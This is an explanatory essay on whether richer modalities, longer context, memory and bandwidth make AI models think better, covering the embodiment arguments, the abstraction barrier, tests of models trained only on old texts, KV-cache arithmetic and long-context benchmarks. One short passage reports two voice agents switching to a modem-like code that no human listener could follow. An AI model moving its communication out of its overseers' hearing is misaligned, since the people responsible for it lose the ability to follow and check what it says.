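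He suspects that language models do the same with meaning. Someone who had never seen a fridge or an apple could learn a grammatical rule that allows "the apple is in the fridge" but not "the fridge is in the apple". With enough text, a model could learn such a rule for every pair of objects and seem to understand size.

The difficulty with this suggestion is the number of rules it requires. For 10,000 objects there are about 100 million ordered pairs, but storing each object's size would replace them with 10,000 numbers. A network with limited capacity is under pressure to find the shorter description, and a table of sizes is already a small part of a model of the world. Spiegel is probably right that networks mix such compact knowledge with unreliable shortcuts, as in his Othello example.

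Spiegel doubts that images and video will supply what text leaves out, because developers commonly give each modality its own encoder and then represent everything as lists of numbers in one shared space. A picture has many correct captions, and many different movements carry out the same instruction, so a single list can't hold everything that matters. The networks that turn these lists back into words or pictures have to fill in the details, and they may do so inconsistently because each learned its own task. He would rather have a single perception system for text, images and video, and a single action system for writing, handling objects and moving around. Much of this objection would not apply to a model that learned from all its modalities together from the start. Such a model would still face the other problem he raises, that there is no store of data on physical action comparable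 to the text and images on the web.

Moore (2022), an earlier and less categorical sceptic, gave an example in *Language Models Understand Us, Poorly* of a photograph in which a finger points at one block in a tower, and the question is whether the tower would fall without it. Moore expected a model trained on text and still images to do badly, because such data leave out too much of the physics. But Moore accepted that enough data and parameters should in theory produce humanlike use of language, and doubted only that anyone could afford it, an objection that weakens as budgets grow.

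The better argument for embodiment is that acting lets a learner test what causes what. A video of a driver braking doesn't show whether she braked for the pedestrian or for the traffic light. A learner who can drive will find out by meeting one without the other, but more video helps only if it happens to include such cases. Genewein and colleagues list a related problem among those that might require major changes to current methods. Models that learn to act from recordings of others can develop self-delusions, because the recordings lack the causal information needed to imitate a decision. Adding modalities doesn't fix this if they are all recordings, but practice in simulators or with robots might.

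Chalmers also replies to this argument, citing experiments in which researchers used a text-only model's internal representations to guide physical action after brief further training. If that holds generally, a system needs some practice of its own but can learn much of what it needs from reading. The embodiment view would gain support if models kept failing at unfamiliar physical tasks however much video they trained on, then improved quickly once they could practise. It would be hard to defend if a model that had only read and watched could untie a new kind of knot on its first few attempts.

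### Concepts from unfamiliar data

Jacob Steinhardt's forecast for 2030 contains the best-known argument that new modalities would bring new intuitions. He reasoned that evolution equipped people to see, move and deal with one another, whereas a model adapts to whatever its training data contain. So by the time models match people at something evolution prepared us for, such as following a video, they will probably be far ahead at tasks it didn't prepare us for. His candidates for new training data included low-level machine code and brain scans. He expected developers to add unfamiliar modalities partly because industries would pay for a model that could discuss and edit proteins in plain language, and partly because text was running short while telescopes and gene sequencers were producing enormous amounts of data.

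Yudkowsky's *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* proposes a "codic cortex", a new sense for computer code. It would ignore differences between programs that do the same job, just as colour vision ignores changes in the light. It could never be perfect, because computer scientists have proved that no procedure can decide, for every possible pair of programs, whether they behave alike. But human vision is fallible too, and a sense that was usually right about ordinary programs would help a programmer greatly.

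Even if sensing as such adds nothing, a model that "senses" proteins could notice patterns that people miss, so Chalmers's argument does not rule out this advantage. The model would have no information that biologists lack, since they can already read a protein's sequence as a string of letters. But only an ideal reasoner gets everything out of its information, and people are very far from ideal. Nobody can look at a few hundred letters and see how the chain will fold, for example, while a model adapted to such data might find patterns in them.

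Having a concept takes more than noticing a pattern. Newton's concept of gravity covered the moon, the tides and falling apples, while a pattern in one set of data may be useless elsewhere. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* describes how researchers at the two universities trained a transformer to predict the motion of planets, then checked whether it had learned the underlying physics. Zhang (2026) reports the result in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a Chinese newspaper article on whether AI can make breakthroughs like Einstein's. The simulated planetary systems all obeyed Newton's laws, but the network produced a different, incorrect law of gravity for each one.

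The experiment shows that raw data from an unfamiliar domain doesn't automatically produce a concept, even when a simple one fits all the data. It's weaker evidence about large multimodal models, because the network was trained only on orbits and little in that training favored a law that also worked elsewhere. Training on tides and falling objects as well might have favored such a law more, but the experiment didn't test this.

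Models of proteins and genomes are a more natural place to look for concepts people lack. To confirm Steinhardt's idea, researchers would have to find something inside the model that matched no textbook concept and use it to explain cases outside the training data; good predictions alone would not be enough. If they kept finding only familiar concepts and local shortcuts, the new modalities would have made the model more skilled without giving it new concepts.

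### The abstraction barrier

Alexander Lerchner of Google DeepMind has proposed a reason why models might never form such concepts. His "abstraction barrier" hypothesis is that systems trained mainly on the products of human thought can't go beyond the concepts in those products. He argues that computation only manipulates symbols, and that turning physical reality into symbols and back requires an agent with experiences.

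Genewein and colleagues, who include Lerchner, treat the barrier as an open question. Today's models took ideas such as "force" and "causality" from human text rather than discovering them. People had extracted these ideas from the world over a long history of proposing and testing. The models combine such ideas very well, so their fast progress on benchmarks may reflect mastery of what people can already define and check, and it may slow beyond that. Spiegel similarly complains that models train only on the end result of a process in which people refined their concepts over hundreds of thousands of years.

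The value of added modalities depends on whether the obstacle is a lack of experience or the choice of training data. If a system has to experience the world, no number of extra sensors will help unless it feels something. If the problem is training on human concepts, a model that learned from raw data and tested its ideas by acting might overcome it. In that case, added modalities would be close to essential for superintelligence.

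Genewein and colleagues illustrate the barrier with a thought experiment similar to Patel's proposed test of an AI that knows only old writing. They imagine a modern model trained on the usual number of tokens but given only the science that predates Newton. It would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism, so they think it very unlikely to reach general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics.

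They are surely right about that, but the comparison is unfair because no human in 1650 could have done it either. It took many physicists more than two centuries and a great many experiments that nobody had performed by 1650, so a model's failure might reflect a lack of evidence rather than a lack of ability. A better question is whether the model could take the next step, from Kepler's laws of planetary motion to Newton's theory of gravity.

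If new concepts have to come from physical experiments, the slowness of those experiments is a more serious problem for the scaling argument. A machine that couldn't form the right concept until a cell culture had grown would be limited in its thinking, so the delay would count against it even under Bostrom's definition. Genewein and colleagues say that intelligence might then grow only as fast as empirical science, though they think very large groups of AI systems might still get around this barrier.

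Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, tries to identify what is missing. Deduction applies a known rule to a case, and induction infers a rule from many cases. Zahavy, who also works at Google DeepMind, argues that neither could have produced general relativity. Einstein had too few puzzling observations for induction, and he couldn't deduce his axioms because they were his starting point. He needed abduction, the invention of a hypothesis that would explain what he knew. According to The Decoder, Zahavy accepts that language models can pick the best of several known explanations, as a doctor does, and could probably derive general relativity if someone gave them Einstein's assumptions. But he thinks they can't invent a cause that no text has described.

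Zahavy's remedy is multimodal models that can simulate the physical world consistently, much as Einstein imagined how things would seem to someone in a falling lift. But he acknowledges that turning a simulation into axioms is the hard part. A video model could produce a perfect film of the lift without representing the fact that falling freely feels the same as floating in space.

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives a mathematical argument suggesting that models can produce new ideas, some of them true, and that the barrier may be telling which ones are true. Discoveries are by definition absent from the training data. Statisticians can estimate how much a sample has missed by counting the items that appear in it exactly once, a method known as the Good–Turing estimate. If 50 of 1,000 observations are of things seen only once, the chance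 that the next observation will be of something new is about 5%. Earlier work used this quantity to put a lower limit on how often a model makes things up, and the paper adapts it to discovery. It describes a narrow frontier of conjectures with a much larger region of falsehoods beyond it, and finds that even the frontier does not fully separate discoveries from hallucinations.

### Models that know only old texts

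Researchers have begun to run versions of the thought experiment. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel et al., 2026) proposes giving an AI system only the knowledge that preceded a breakthrough and seeing whether it can make the breakthrough itself. In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested training a model on everything up to 1911 to see whether it could find general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The pre-Newtonian version can't be carried out literally because people before Newton didn't leave trillions of words.

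The independent researcher Michael Hla trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900 and tried to get it to derive quantum mechanics and relativity. Zhang reports that Hla described to the model phenomena that physicists of the time could already observe, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta. It mostly failed, imitating the style of old physics books without following the physics.

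The good answer is hard to interpret. Newton had argued that light consists of particles two centuries before Einstein, so a model could get near the right answer by recombining old ideas. Anyone who reads enough answers with the correct theory in mind will also find a few that resemble it. The standard base model's training data also included some material from after the cut-off, according to the model card for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, a stricter version with 3.29 billion parameters.

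In the largest such project, *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) tested models on programming instead. They trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, and a "modern twin" of the same design on web text. They also trained smaller pairs. They then showed the models a few short Python programs and asked them to write new ones, with 100 attempts at each problem. No text from before 1931 contains a computer program in the modern sense, so the old-text models had to learn what one was from the examples.

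They did far worse than the modern models, though they improved slowly with size. All their correct programs were single lines or small changes to an example. In the best case, the model was given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues take this as a hint that it understood inverse functions. This is a small success, and it shows a model learning a concept from examples, which is easier than inventing one.

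Some of the gap comes from data quality. In controlled experiments, Levine and colleagues found that models trained on standard machine transcriptions of old books learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same books. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. On general knowledge tests, removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the difference between the twin models.

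Text from after the cut-off leaked into the training data here too, since the model had information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) offers a systematic way to check for such leaks. It uses 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025, measuring how surprising a description of each is to a model and testing whether the model can recall them. If it can recall events from after its cut-off, later text has probably slipped in. Leaks can produce a false success but can't explain a failure. The results so far are mostly failures, but the models were small and their text was dirty, either of which can explain a failure, so the results are only weak evidence for a barrier.

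*Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) describes a Classical Chinese language model that shows what the barrier might look like. The model explained the internet in the language of Qing dynasty officials discussing manufacturing quotas, and Bitcoin through the ritual use of jade in the Zhou dynasty. Its grammar was flawless, but its explanations were wrong. However, it was given only the words, and a Qing official given only the word "Bitcoin" would have done no better. To test whether a model can form a concept, researchers have to give it evidence from which someone could form it.

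Another approach is to use a modern model and disguise the history. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gave an open-weight model with 20 billion parameters pairs of rival explanations and asked which one reinterpreted the facts. One pair set Einstein's relativity against the older aether theory, and another set dark energy against dust that dims distant stars. Two of the five pairs were invented as controls. The model was right 87% of the time with the real names, but only 48% of the time, about chance, when every name was replaced. It still got the disguised relativity pair right every time, because relativity's formula is recognisable whatever the symbols. On the other four pairs, it got 17 of the 48 disguised trials right.

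This suggests that the model was recalling which theory had won. However, it was a fairly small model by 2026 standards, and five pairs is a small sample. The result also fits poorly with Zahavy's distinction, because choosing between two ready-made explanations is the kind of abduction he thinks language models can do.

The best evidence against the barrier comes from mathematics. In May 2026 an AI system refuted an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Zhang reports that Sendhil Mullainathan, an MIT computer scientist who worked on the orbit experiment, called this real conceptual progress because the system introduced some small new abstractions, although it also drew on ideas already in the literature. That counts against the claim that models can only rearrange human concepts. It is weaker evidence about concepts that have to come from the physical world, since even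 Chalmers's pure thinker could do mathematics.

A clean test would need a larger model that had a verified training cut-off and could solve the ordinary physics problems of its period. If it proposed several later theories clearly enough to derive their predictions, the barrier could not be a general limit on models trained on human text. If it failed despite having the evidence the discoverers had, the barrier would look much more real. Lerchner's stronger claim is harder to test, because if a machine invented a new concept, someone could always reply that it must have had experiences.

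## Calculations of machine and human memory and bandwidth

Theory does not settle whether more memory and bandwidth would make a model think better. We can use simple arithmetic to estimate how far machines are ahead of people in both and what it would take to extend the lead, although some of the results change by a factor of a hundred or more depending on what we count.

### How much experience fits in a context window

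Amodei equated a million tokens with days of human learning, and Patel thought that six months on the job might take 10 million or 100 million. The research group Epoch AI made a similar estimate, assuming that an AI agent records its work as screenshots, at 250 tokens an image and two images a second. The agent would use 500 tokens a second and fill a context window of 1 million tokens in 2,000 seconds, or about half an hour. Ten million tokens would hold about six hours of work, and 10 billion would hold about eight months.

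Those eight months, counted around the clock, come to about 5,600 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work. Patel's editors take six months, or about 1,000 working hours, to learn their job. Recording 1,000 hours of screen work would take 1.8 billion tokens, 1,800 times Claude Fable 5.1's context window.

Text is far more compact. Epoch AI imagines a person who reads 30,000 tokens a day, roughly three research papers, and thinks for six hours at the speed of speech, which adds 60,000. It rounds the total up to 100,000 tokens a day, or about 35 million a year. At that rate, a million tokens cover ten days, close to Amodei's figure, and six months of working days come to only about 12.5 million.

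The screen recording therefore takes over 140 times as many tokens as the text for the same six months. The recording is wasteful because most screenshots repeat the one before, and a sensible system would store only the changes. But the text estimate leaves out whatever nobody puts into words, such as Patel's taste in clips. Epoch AI grants that a text summary loses some of this tacit knowledge, and suggests that a model could use idle time to process its recent experience and store the result in a richer form than text. Companies would also have to record much more of their work digitally, and the model's effective context would have to grow along with its context window.

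### The cost of keeping everything in view

For each token, every attention layer of a transformer computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. The network compares the new token's query with the key of every earlier token. The better the match, the more of the earlier token's value it mixes into its representation of the new one. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change, so the software stores them instead of computing them again. Engineers call this store the key-value cache. Its size follows from the design of the network:

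bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

The 2 is there because each token needs both a key and a value. A head is one of several attention calculations that run in parallel within a layer, and the head size is the length of each key or value. An open-weight model with about 70 billion weights might have 80 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head size of 128 and 2 bytes per number. Each token then takes up 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 megabytes, and a million tokens take up about 330 gigabytes. That is more than twice the 140 gigabytes the model's weights take up, and every user with a different million tokens needs a separate cache.

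A token of English is about four characters, or 4 bytes, so the cache is about 80,000 times larger than the text it represents. At the same size per token, the cache for 10 billion tokens would take up 3.3 petabytes for a single user. According to Epoch AI, Google DeepMind chose not to release a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with a 10-million-token window because it cost too much to run.

The amount of computation grows even faster than the cache. With full attention, each token is compared with all the earlier ones, so an input of n tokens needs about n²/2 comparisons in each head, and an input ten times longer needs a hundred times as many. Suppose the example model has 64 query heads that share the 8 sets of keys and values. Each earlier token then adds about 2.6 million operations (4 × 80 layers × 64 heads × 128 numbers) to the processing of a new one. The rest of the network needs about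 140 billion operations per token, two for each weight, at any context length. Attention takes less computation than the rest of the network until the context reaches about 53,000 tokens, but for the millionth token it takes nearly 19 times as much.

A long context also slows the model's writing, because the hardware has to read the whole cache to produce each new token. Chips that can read 8 terabytes a second would need about 0.04 seconds to read a 330-gigabyte cache, so the model could write at most about 24 tokens a second for that user. Spreading the cache over more chips raises this limit but also the cost. Longer context and higher bandwidth therefore compete for the same hardware, though they are listed as separate machine advantages.

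### What the cheaper methods give up

Sparse attention compares each new token with only some of the earlier ones, such as the latest few thousand or a set picked out by a quick preliminary search. Comparing each token with 4,000 others takes about 4 billion comparisons per head for a million-token input, instead of 500 billion. However, the selection may leave out a passage that matters. If the model might need any earlier token later, the hardware still has to store the full cache.

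Recurrent layers replace the growing cache with a fixed-size store that the network updates after every token. Computation then grows only in proportion to the length of the input, and memory stays constant. But a fixed-size store can't hold an unlimited number of exact details, so the layer must select what to keep before the question arrives. Designers can compromise by mixing the two kinds of layer. If 60 of the 80 layers in the example were recurrent, the cache for a million tokens would shrink from 330 gigabytes to about 82.

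Compaction does not change the network. When the context window is nearly full, the model writes a summary of the work so far, and the software deletes the original. This can continue indefinitely, and people do much the same when they keep notes. But reducing 1 million tokens to 10,000 discards 99% of the text, possibly including a client's passing remark that matters a month later. Mistakes in one summary also carry over into the next.

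With retrieval, the originals stay on a disk, and the software loads passages into the context when a search finds them. Ten billion tokens of text take up about 40 gigabytes, which would fit on a phone. But the model sees only what the search returns. It can easily find the clause in a contract about late delivery, but it is much less likely to notice that two dull documents written years apart contradict each other, because nothing prompts it to look for both.

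One of the better arguments for long context is that a model can connect distant parts of its material because it can attend to all of it at once. The cheaper ways to handle long inputs weaken this argument, because each limits how much the model attends to at once. A model with good notes and a searchable library is still very useful, but a human expert can have those too. So a claim that a system "handles 10 billion tokens" means much less if the system uses retrieval than if it attends to all of them at once.

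### Reading, writing and thinking speeds

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) surveyed measurements from typing, memory contests, video games and laboratory tasks, and found that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information a second. An expert typist writes 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. A champion at solving the Rubik's cube blindfolded first looks at it for about 5.5 seconds. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so the champion takes in about 65 bits in that time, or about 12 bits a second.

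These figures count only the differences that matter to the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) gives the example of typing, where pressing a different key changes the text but pressing the same key harder does not. The method therefore measures deliberate choice and leaves out much of what the brain does. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reports an objection by Sauerbrei and Pruszynski that the limit doesn't apply to the unconscious control of movement, which they say accounts for most of a person's information throughput. The objection matters a great deal for comparisons with robots, but much less for reading, writing and reasoning.

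Zheng and Meister estimate that the 6 million cone cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second, and that the optic nerve can carry at most 100 million. By their estimates, sensory intake is about 100 million times larger than behavioural output, a ratio they suggest may be the largest unexplained number in brain science.

A fair comparison of models with people requires the same measure for both, so the table counts each word as five characters and each character as one bit.

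| Activity | Words a minute | Bits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Expert typing | 120 | 10 |
| Following a spoken presentation | 160 | 13 |
| Reading non-fiction | 238 | 20 |
| Model writing 100 tokens a second | 4,500 | 375 |
| Model taking in three short novels in ten seconds | 1,350,000 | about 110,000 |

The typing and listening speeds come from Zheng and Meister, and the reading speed from Xie and Alanwar. A hundred tokens a second is an ordinary speed for a large commercial model. The last row gives rough figures for Genewein and colleagues' observation that models can take in several books in seconds. Published estimates for people are sometimes higher, at 28 to 45 bits a second for reading and 39 for speech, probably because they treat language as less predictable. The same assumption would raise the models' figures too.

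A model's speed advantage over a person is therefore more than 5,000-fold in reading but only about 40-fold in writing. A transformer can process all the tokens of an input in parallel, but it normally writes its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before. It writes its chain of thought the same way, so when it reasons step by step, it is tens of times faster than a person rather than thousands.

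Even that advantage is recent. In April 2023 Jacob Steinhardt measured GPT-4 at about 370 words a minute, just below the 380 he assumed for human thought. But he noted that operators can trade total output for speed. He estimated that cutting total output by a factor of k can make a model k² times faster, so a model that produced a fifth as much overall could think 25 times as fast.

### Has a child seen more data than a language model?

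Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who led AI research at Meta for 12 years, uses the sensory figures to argue that human-level AI needs data from the physical world. In *World Models*, LeCun (2026) estimates that a typical language model is trained on 30 trillion tokens of text at 3 bytes each, or 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If 2 million optic nerve fibres each carry one byte a second, the child has received 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes alone.

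Two years earlier, LeCun (2024) estimated that the child had received 50 times as much data as the model. That estimate assumed that each nerve fibre carried 10 bytes a second and that the model was trained on 10 trillion tokens of 2 bytes each. The child's lead has since shrunk to about 20%, mainly because he cut the assumed rate per fibre to a tenth. The lower rate looks more accurate because it gives 16 million bits a second for both eyes together, close to an older estimate, cited by Xie and Alanwar, of about 10 million for each eye. But a 20% lead for either side means little when changing one assumption can shift the result tenfold.

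LeCun's broader claim doesn't depend on the exact ratio. He argued in 2024 that people learn most of what they know by observing and interacting with the world rather than through language (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). Word counts give this some support. Frank (2023) estimates that a person takes in 30 million to 400 million words by age 20, while the typical language model in LeCun's comparison trains on about 20 trillion, at least 50,000 times as many. Yet even a child who hears little language can learn the rules of a new board game, while language models trained on human amounts of text produce incoherent continuations at best. Something besides language must be helping the child. It could be the senses, but it could also be what evolution built into the brain, as the LessWrong post *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues.

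Visual data are also highly redundant, so a byte of video carries much less information than a byte of text. Xie and Alanwar cite a method that rebuilds a realistic image from 0.003 bits per pixel, using a caption and a coarse code for the picture. At that rate, a photograph of 300 by 300 pixels would need 270 bits instead of about 2 million, though much of the fine detail would be made up. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports LeCun's answer that the data are redundant but dense with information about how the world works.

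Zheng and Meister doubt that the brain retains much of its sensory input. They discuss an experiment in which researchers raised kittens among vertical stripes, and the wiring of the kittens' visual cortex partly reorganised. The kittens saw edges within a range of about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180, so even perfect learning of the new pattern amounted to log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. This shows how a brain can adapt to an enormous stream of images while learning very little from it. But the calculation covers only the statistics of edges, and a child watching cups fall and doors close also learns facts about objects.

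A child who kept 10 bits from every waking second would have 72 megabytes by the age of four, less than a millionth of LeCun's figure. LeCun's training text, at one bit per character, comes to about 15 terabytes, so on this count the model has received 200,000 times as much information as the child. Which count to use depends mainly on how much the brain learns from what it never consciously notices. Zheng and Meister allow that such learning might bypass the 10-bit limit, but they know of no convincing explanation of how it would.

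People born blind provide a more direct test. In the discussion below *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes guesses that over 99% of sensory data are visual, but points out that blind and deafblind people are about as capable as others, except where the missing sense is directly relevant. Blind people even learn much about how things look. According to Xie and Alanwar, their judgments of animals' shape, size and texture largely match those of sighted people, and only their judgments of colour differ much.

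This is strong evidence against explaining human intelligence by the volume of visual data. It is weaker evidence against explaining it by sensory data in general, because a blind child still spends every day touching things, moving about and finding out what happens. Byrnes's 99% may also be too high. Xie and Alanwar cite an estimate from the 1980s that touch carries data at a tenth of the rate of vision, which would make vision about 90% of the total.

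Byrnes adds that a fair comparison should include the images in the models' training data. This changes the result for multimodal models. LeCun reports that V-JEPA 2, a video model developed at Meta, trained on a million hours of video, over 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake. Children may still learn more from each hour, since they choose where to look and can act on what they see, but a lack of visual data can no longer explain what the models fail to understand.

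### Learning in a million copies at once

Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, argues that digital minds have a large advantage in sharing what they learn. People have to put knowledge into words, and the listener has to rebuild it from them. Identical copies of a model can share the changes to their weights directly. If N copies each process different data, the update is

new weights = old weights − step size × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N

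where each g is the gradient that one copy calculates, a list showing how changing each weight would affect its errors. After the update all the copies are still identical, and each has learned from data that only one of them saw. A sentence of 20 words carries about 100 bits by the measure used above. A gradient for a model with 70 billion weights takes up about a trillion. Much of that is noise or repetition, so the ratio of ten billion to one greatly exaggerates the difference in useful information, but the channel is still far wider than speech.

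Developers already use this method during training. Continuing it after release would be unusual, because they normally keep the weights fixed from then on. The Next Web describes a related plan of LeCun's called Tapestry. Under the plan, many countries would train versions of one model on their own private data and send only the weights to a central server, which would average them.

Steinhardt, who credits Hinton with the argument, estimated how fast such learning could be by 2030. He expected developers to train a 2030 model with enough computing power to run it for 1.8 million years at human speed, with a likely range of 400,000 to 10 million. If the training run lasted no more than 1.2 years, the same hardware could afterwards run about 1.5 million copies at once. Counting users gave a similar result, since a service with 250 million daily users would produce about a million person-days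 of text a day. He estimated that at least a million copies could learn in parallel, together gaining about 2,500 human years of experience a day.

Steinhardt also assumed that so many copies would waste little of what they saw. Averaging more gradients makes an update more accurate, but beyond a point called the critical batch size, extra data add little. He expected the waste to be small because training runs routinely use batches of millions of tokens. The waste would be larger if the copies were doing similar work. When a million copies make independent measurements of the same thing, the average is only about 1,000 times as accurate as one measurement, because random error shrinks with the square root of the number of measurements.

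Some experience can't be collected in parallel. A million copies running for one day collect a million days of experience, but none of them sees how a six-month project ends. Most conversations also end without anyone telling the model whether its advice was good. The estimate is therefore most plausible for skills with many short, separate examples and quick feedback, such as fixing bugs or answering common medical questions, and much less plausible for running a company. However, copies could learn from a thousand companies at once, which a human executive can't do, so even slow parallel learning could put them ahead after several years.

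Copies can also share context without changing any weights. One instance sends its cache to another, which then has exactly the same context. For the 330 gigabytes in the earlier example, this takes about 26 seconds over a 100-gigabit connection. Different models can't exchange caches like this, but they can communicate in forms other than English. Xie and Alanwar describe a demonstration from early 2025 in which two voice agents each confirmed that the other was an AI, then switched to a modem-like sound code that no human listener could follow.

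### Does a narrow channel force abstraction?

By contrast, Neil Lawrence argues that people form deep abstractions because they communicate so slowly, and that machines might never need to form them. In *Living Together* (2017), he defines an "embodiment factor" as computing power divided by communication bandwidth. A desktop computer that does 10 billion operations a second and sends a billion bits a second has a factor of about 10. For a person, he assumes that simulating the brain would take about 10¹⁸ operations a second and that people communicate at about 100 bits a second, which gives a factor of about 10¹⁶.

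He compares the human mind to a Formula 1 engine in a car with bicycle-width tyres, where the driver needs extraordinary control to use the engine's power. People can tell each other so little that each needs a rich internal model of the world and of other people to fill in the rest. In one of his examples, a woman sits in silence because her mother, who had been seriously ill, has died. Her partner comes home and, without a word, starts to make her favourite hot drink. When she hears the kettle boil, she bursts into tears because she realises he knows her mother has died.

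The calculation can't show that the narrow channel produced the intelligence. A cat also has a powerful brain and communicates very little, so its factor must be enormous too, yet cats don't form abstract theories. A high factor is therefore at most one condition among several for intelligence. The other calculations of memory and bandwidth have the same weakness, because nobody has a formula that converts bits per second or gigabytes of cache into the ability to solve problems. Zheng and Meister also can't explain why a brain with billions of neurons produces only 10 bits a second.

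The factor of 10 also describes a language model poorly. The 70-billion-weight example does about 140 billion operations to write one token, which carries roughly 4 bits, so it does about 35 billion operations per bit. On a scale of powers of ten, that is closer to Lawrence's figure for a human than to his figure for a desktop computer. A model that works through text therefore communicates slowly relative to how much it computes, even if the data centre it runs in can transfer data much faster.

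Genewein and colleagues partly answer Lawrence by arguing that models trained on human data seem to acquire human abstractions and can reason with them, but they are unsure whether this is enough to get past the abstraction barrier. Xie and Alanwar argue that people need a shared code of discrete words because their minds are separate and the channel between them is noisy, which would also be true of fast minds. They think the slowness of human thought explains only how compressed the code is. If they are right, separate AI systems would still have a reason to develop shared concepts, though copies that merge their weights would have less reason to do so.

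Limited storage may also force a model to compress information, as limited speech forces people to. The example model's weights take up 140 gigabytes, while LeCun's typical training text takes up 90 terabytes, over 600 times as much. The model can't memorise the text word for word, so it has to find regularities that let it predict more of the text with less storage.

A long context creates no such pressure. The cache keeps a separate record of every token, so a model can look up a detail without working out the rule behind it. Lawrence's worry therefore applies more to context than to training, and the methods that discard information might sometimes help. A model that had to reduce a month of laboratory notes to a page might discover a pattern it would have missed with all the notes in view. Researchers could test this by giving one model the complete notes and another only its own summaries,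 then asking both to predict the results of experiments neither had seen.

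## Controlled tests of long context

The simplest way to test how input length affects a model is to lengthen the input and keep the question the same. Some tests add irrelevant filler to measure effective context. An ideal reasoner would score the same with or without the filler, so any drop in the score is a defect of the model. Fewer tests add useful text, such as more examples of a skill, which should raise the score. These tests help show whether more context makes a model think better.

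### Finding a planted fact

The best-known early test is the "needle in a haystack". In 2023 the engineer Greg Kamradt hid one sentence in a long series of essays about start-ups. The sentence said that the best thing to do in San Francisco was to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day. He then asked the model what the best thing to do in San Francisco was.

Models of that period often failed at something similar even with short inputs. *Lost in the Middle* (Nelson Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested models on questions accompanied by 20 passages, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that passage's position. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered about 76% of the questions correctly when the passage came first, 63% when it came last and 54% when it was in the middle. With no passages, it answered 56% correctly, slightly more than when the answer was in the middle.

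The needle test soon became too easy. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) notes that the planted sentence stands out because it has nothing to do with the text around it, and that few real tasks are like this. OpenAI's MRCR test is harder. In a long artificial conversation, a user asks for many short pieces of writing and makes one of the requests, such as for a poem about tapirs, eight times. The model then has to reproduce, say, the third of the eight poems. Searching for "tapir" isn't enough, because all eight poems match.

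GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on this test with inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% with inputs of 512,000 to 1 million, according to the programmer Simon Willison. The model's window holds 1 million tokens, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, a profile by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. So the effective context of at least one leading model is now close to its advertised context when the model is told plainly what to look for. No person could reproduce a poem word for word after hearing half a million words of conversation, so this is an advantage over human memory.

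### Finding a fact without matching words

NoLiMa, a benchmark from early 2025 whose name is short for "no literal matching", removes the words that the question and the hidden sentence have in common. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), the hidden sentence is "Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House", and the question is which character has been to Dresden. Answering requires knowledge that the opera house is in Dresden, and the model has to find the connection among thousands of other sentences.

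This small change made the task much harder. In the original experiments, GPT-4o's score fell from 99.3% on short inputs to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens. At that length, 11 of the 13 models scored less than half their short-input scores. All 13 models had advertised context windows of at least 128,000 tokens.

Newer models still show the decline. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested the open-weight models DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3, along with Jev, which chooses from a fixed set of answers. Its tests included BABILong, which scatters simple facts about people's movements through the text of books, and a multiple-choice version of NoLiMa. All three models became less accurate as the text grew from 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, which is still under 2% of a million-token window. On BABILong, they also made the least use of evidence in the middle of the text, as GPT-3.5 Turbo had three years earlier.

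The content of the filler also affects performance. *UNREAL* (2026) always included the passage with the answer, and added either random passages or ones that a search had picked for their similarity to the question. The similar passages hurt performance more, and the difference grew as more were added. Much real work involves this kind of similar material. A law firm's files contain hundreds of clauses that resemble the one a lawyer needs, so tests with random filler probably overstate how well models would do there.

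### Combining many facts

GraphWalks, another OpenAI test, fills the context window with a list of links between nodes whose names are random strings. In a tiny version, A links to B and C, B links to D, and C links to E. A "parents" question asks which nodes link directly to D, and the answer is B. A "breadth-first search" question asks which nodes are exactly two links from A, and the answer is D and E. The parents question needs one search through the list, while the breadth-first question needs several, each starting from the results of the one before.

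Anthropic published GraphWalks F1 scores in its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5. An F1 score falls when a model leaves out a correct node or adds a wrong one. The table lists these scores beside Willison's figures for MRCR.

| Model | Test | Shorter inputs | Longer inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | MRCR, eight identical requests | 100% (256K–512K) | 96.3% (512K–1M) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | GraphWalks, parents | 99.96% (256K) | 97.5% (1M) |
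| Claude Mythos 5 | GraphWalks, breadth-first | 91.1% (256K) | 79.4% (1M) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | GraphWalks, parents | 99.3% (256K) | 83.3% (1M) |
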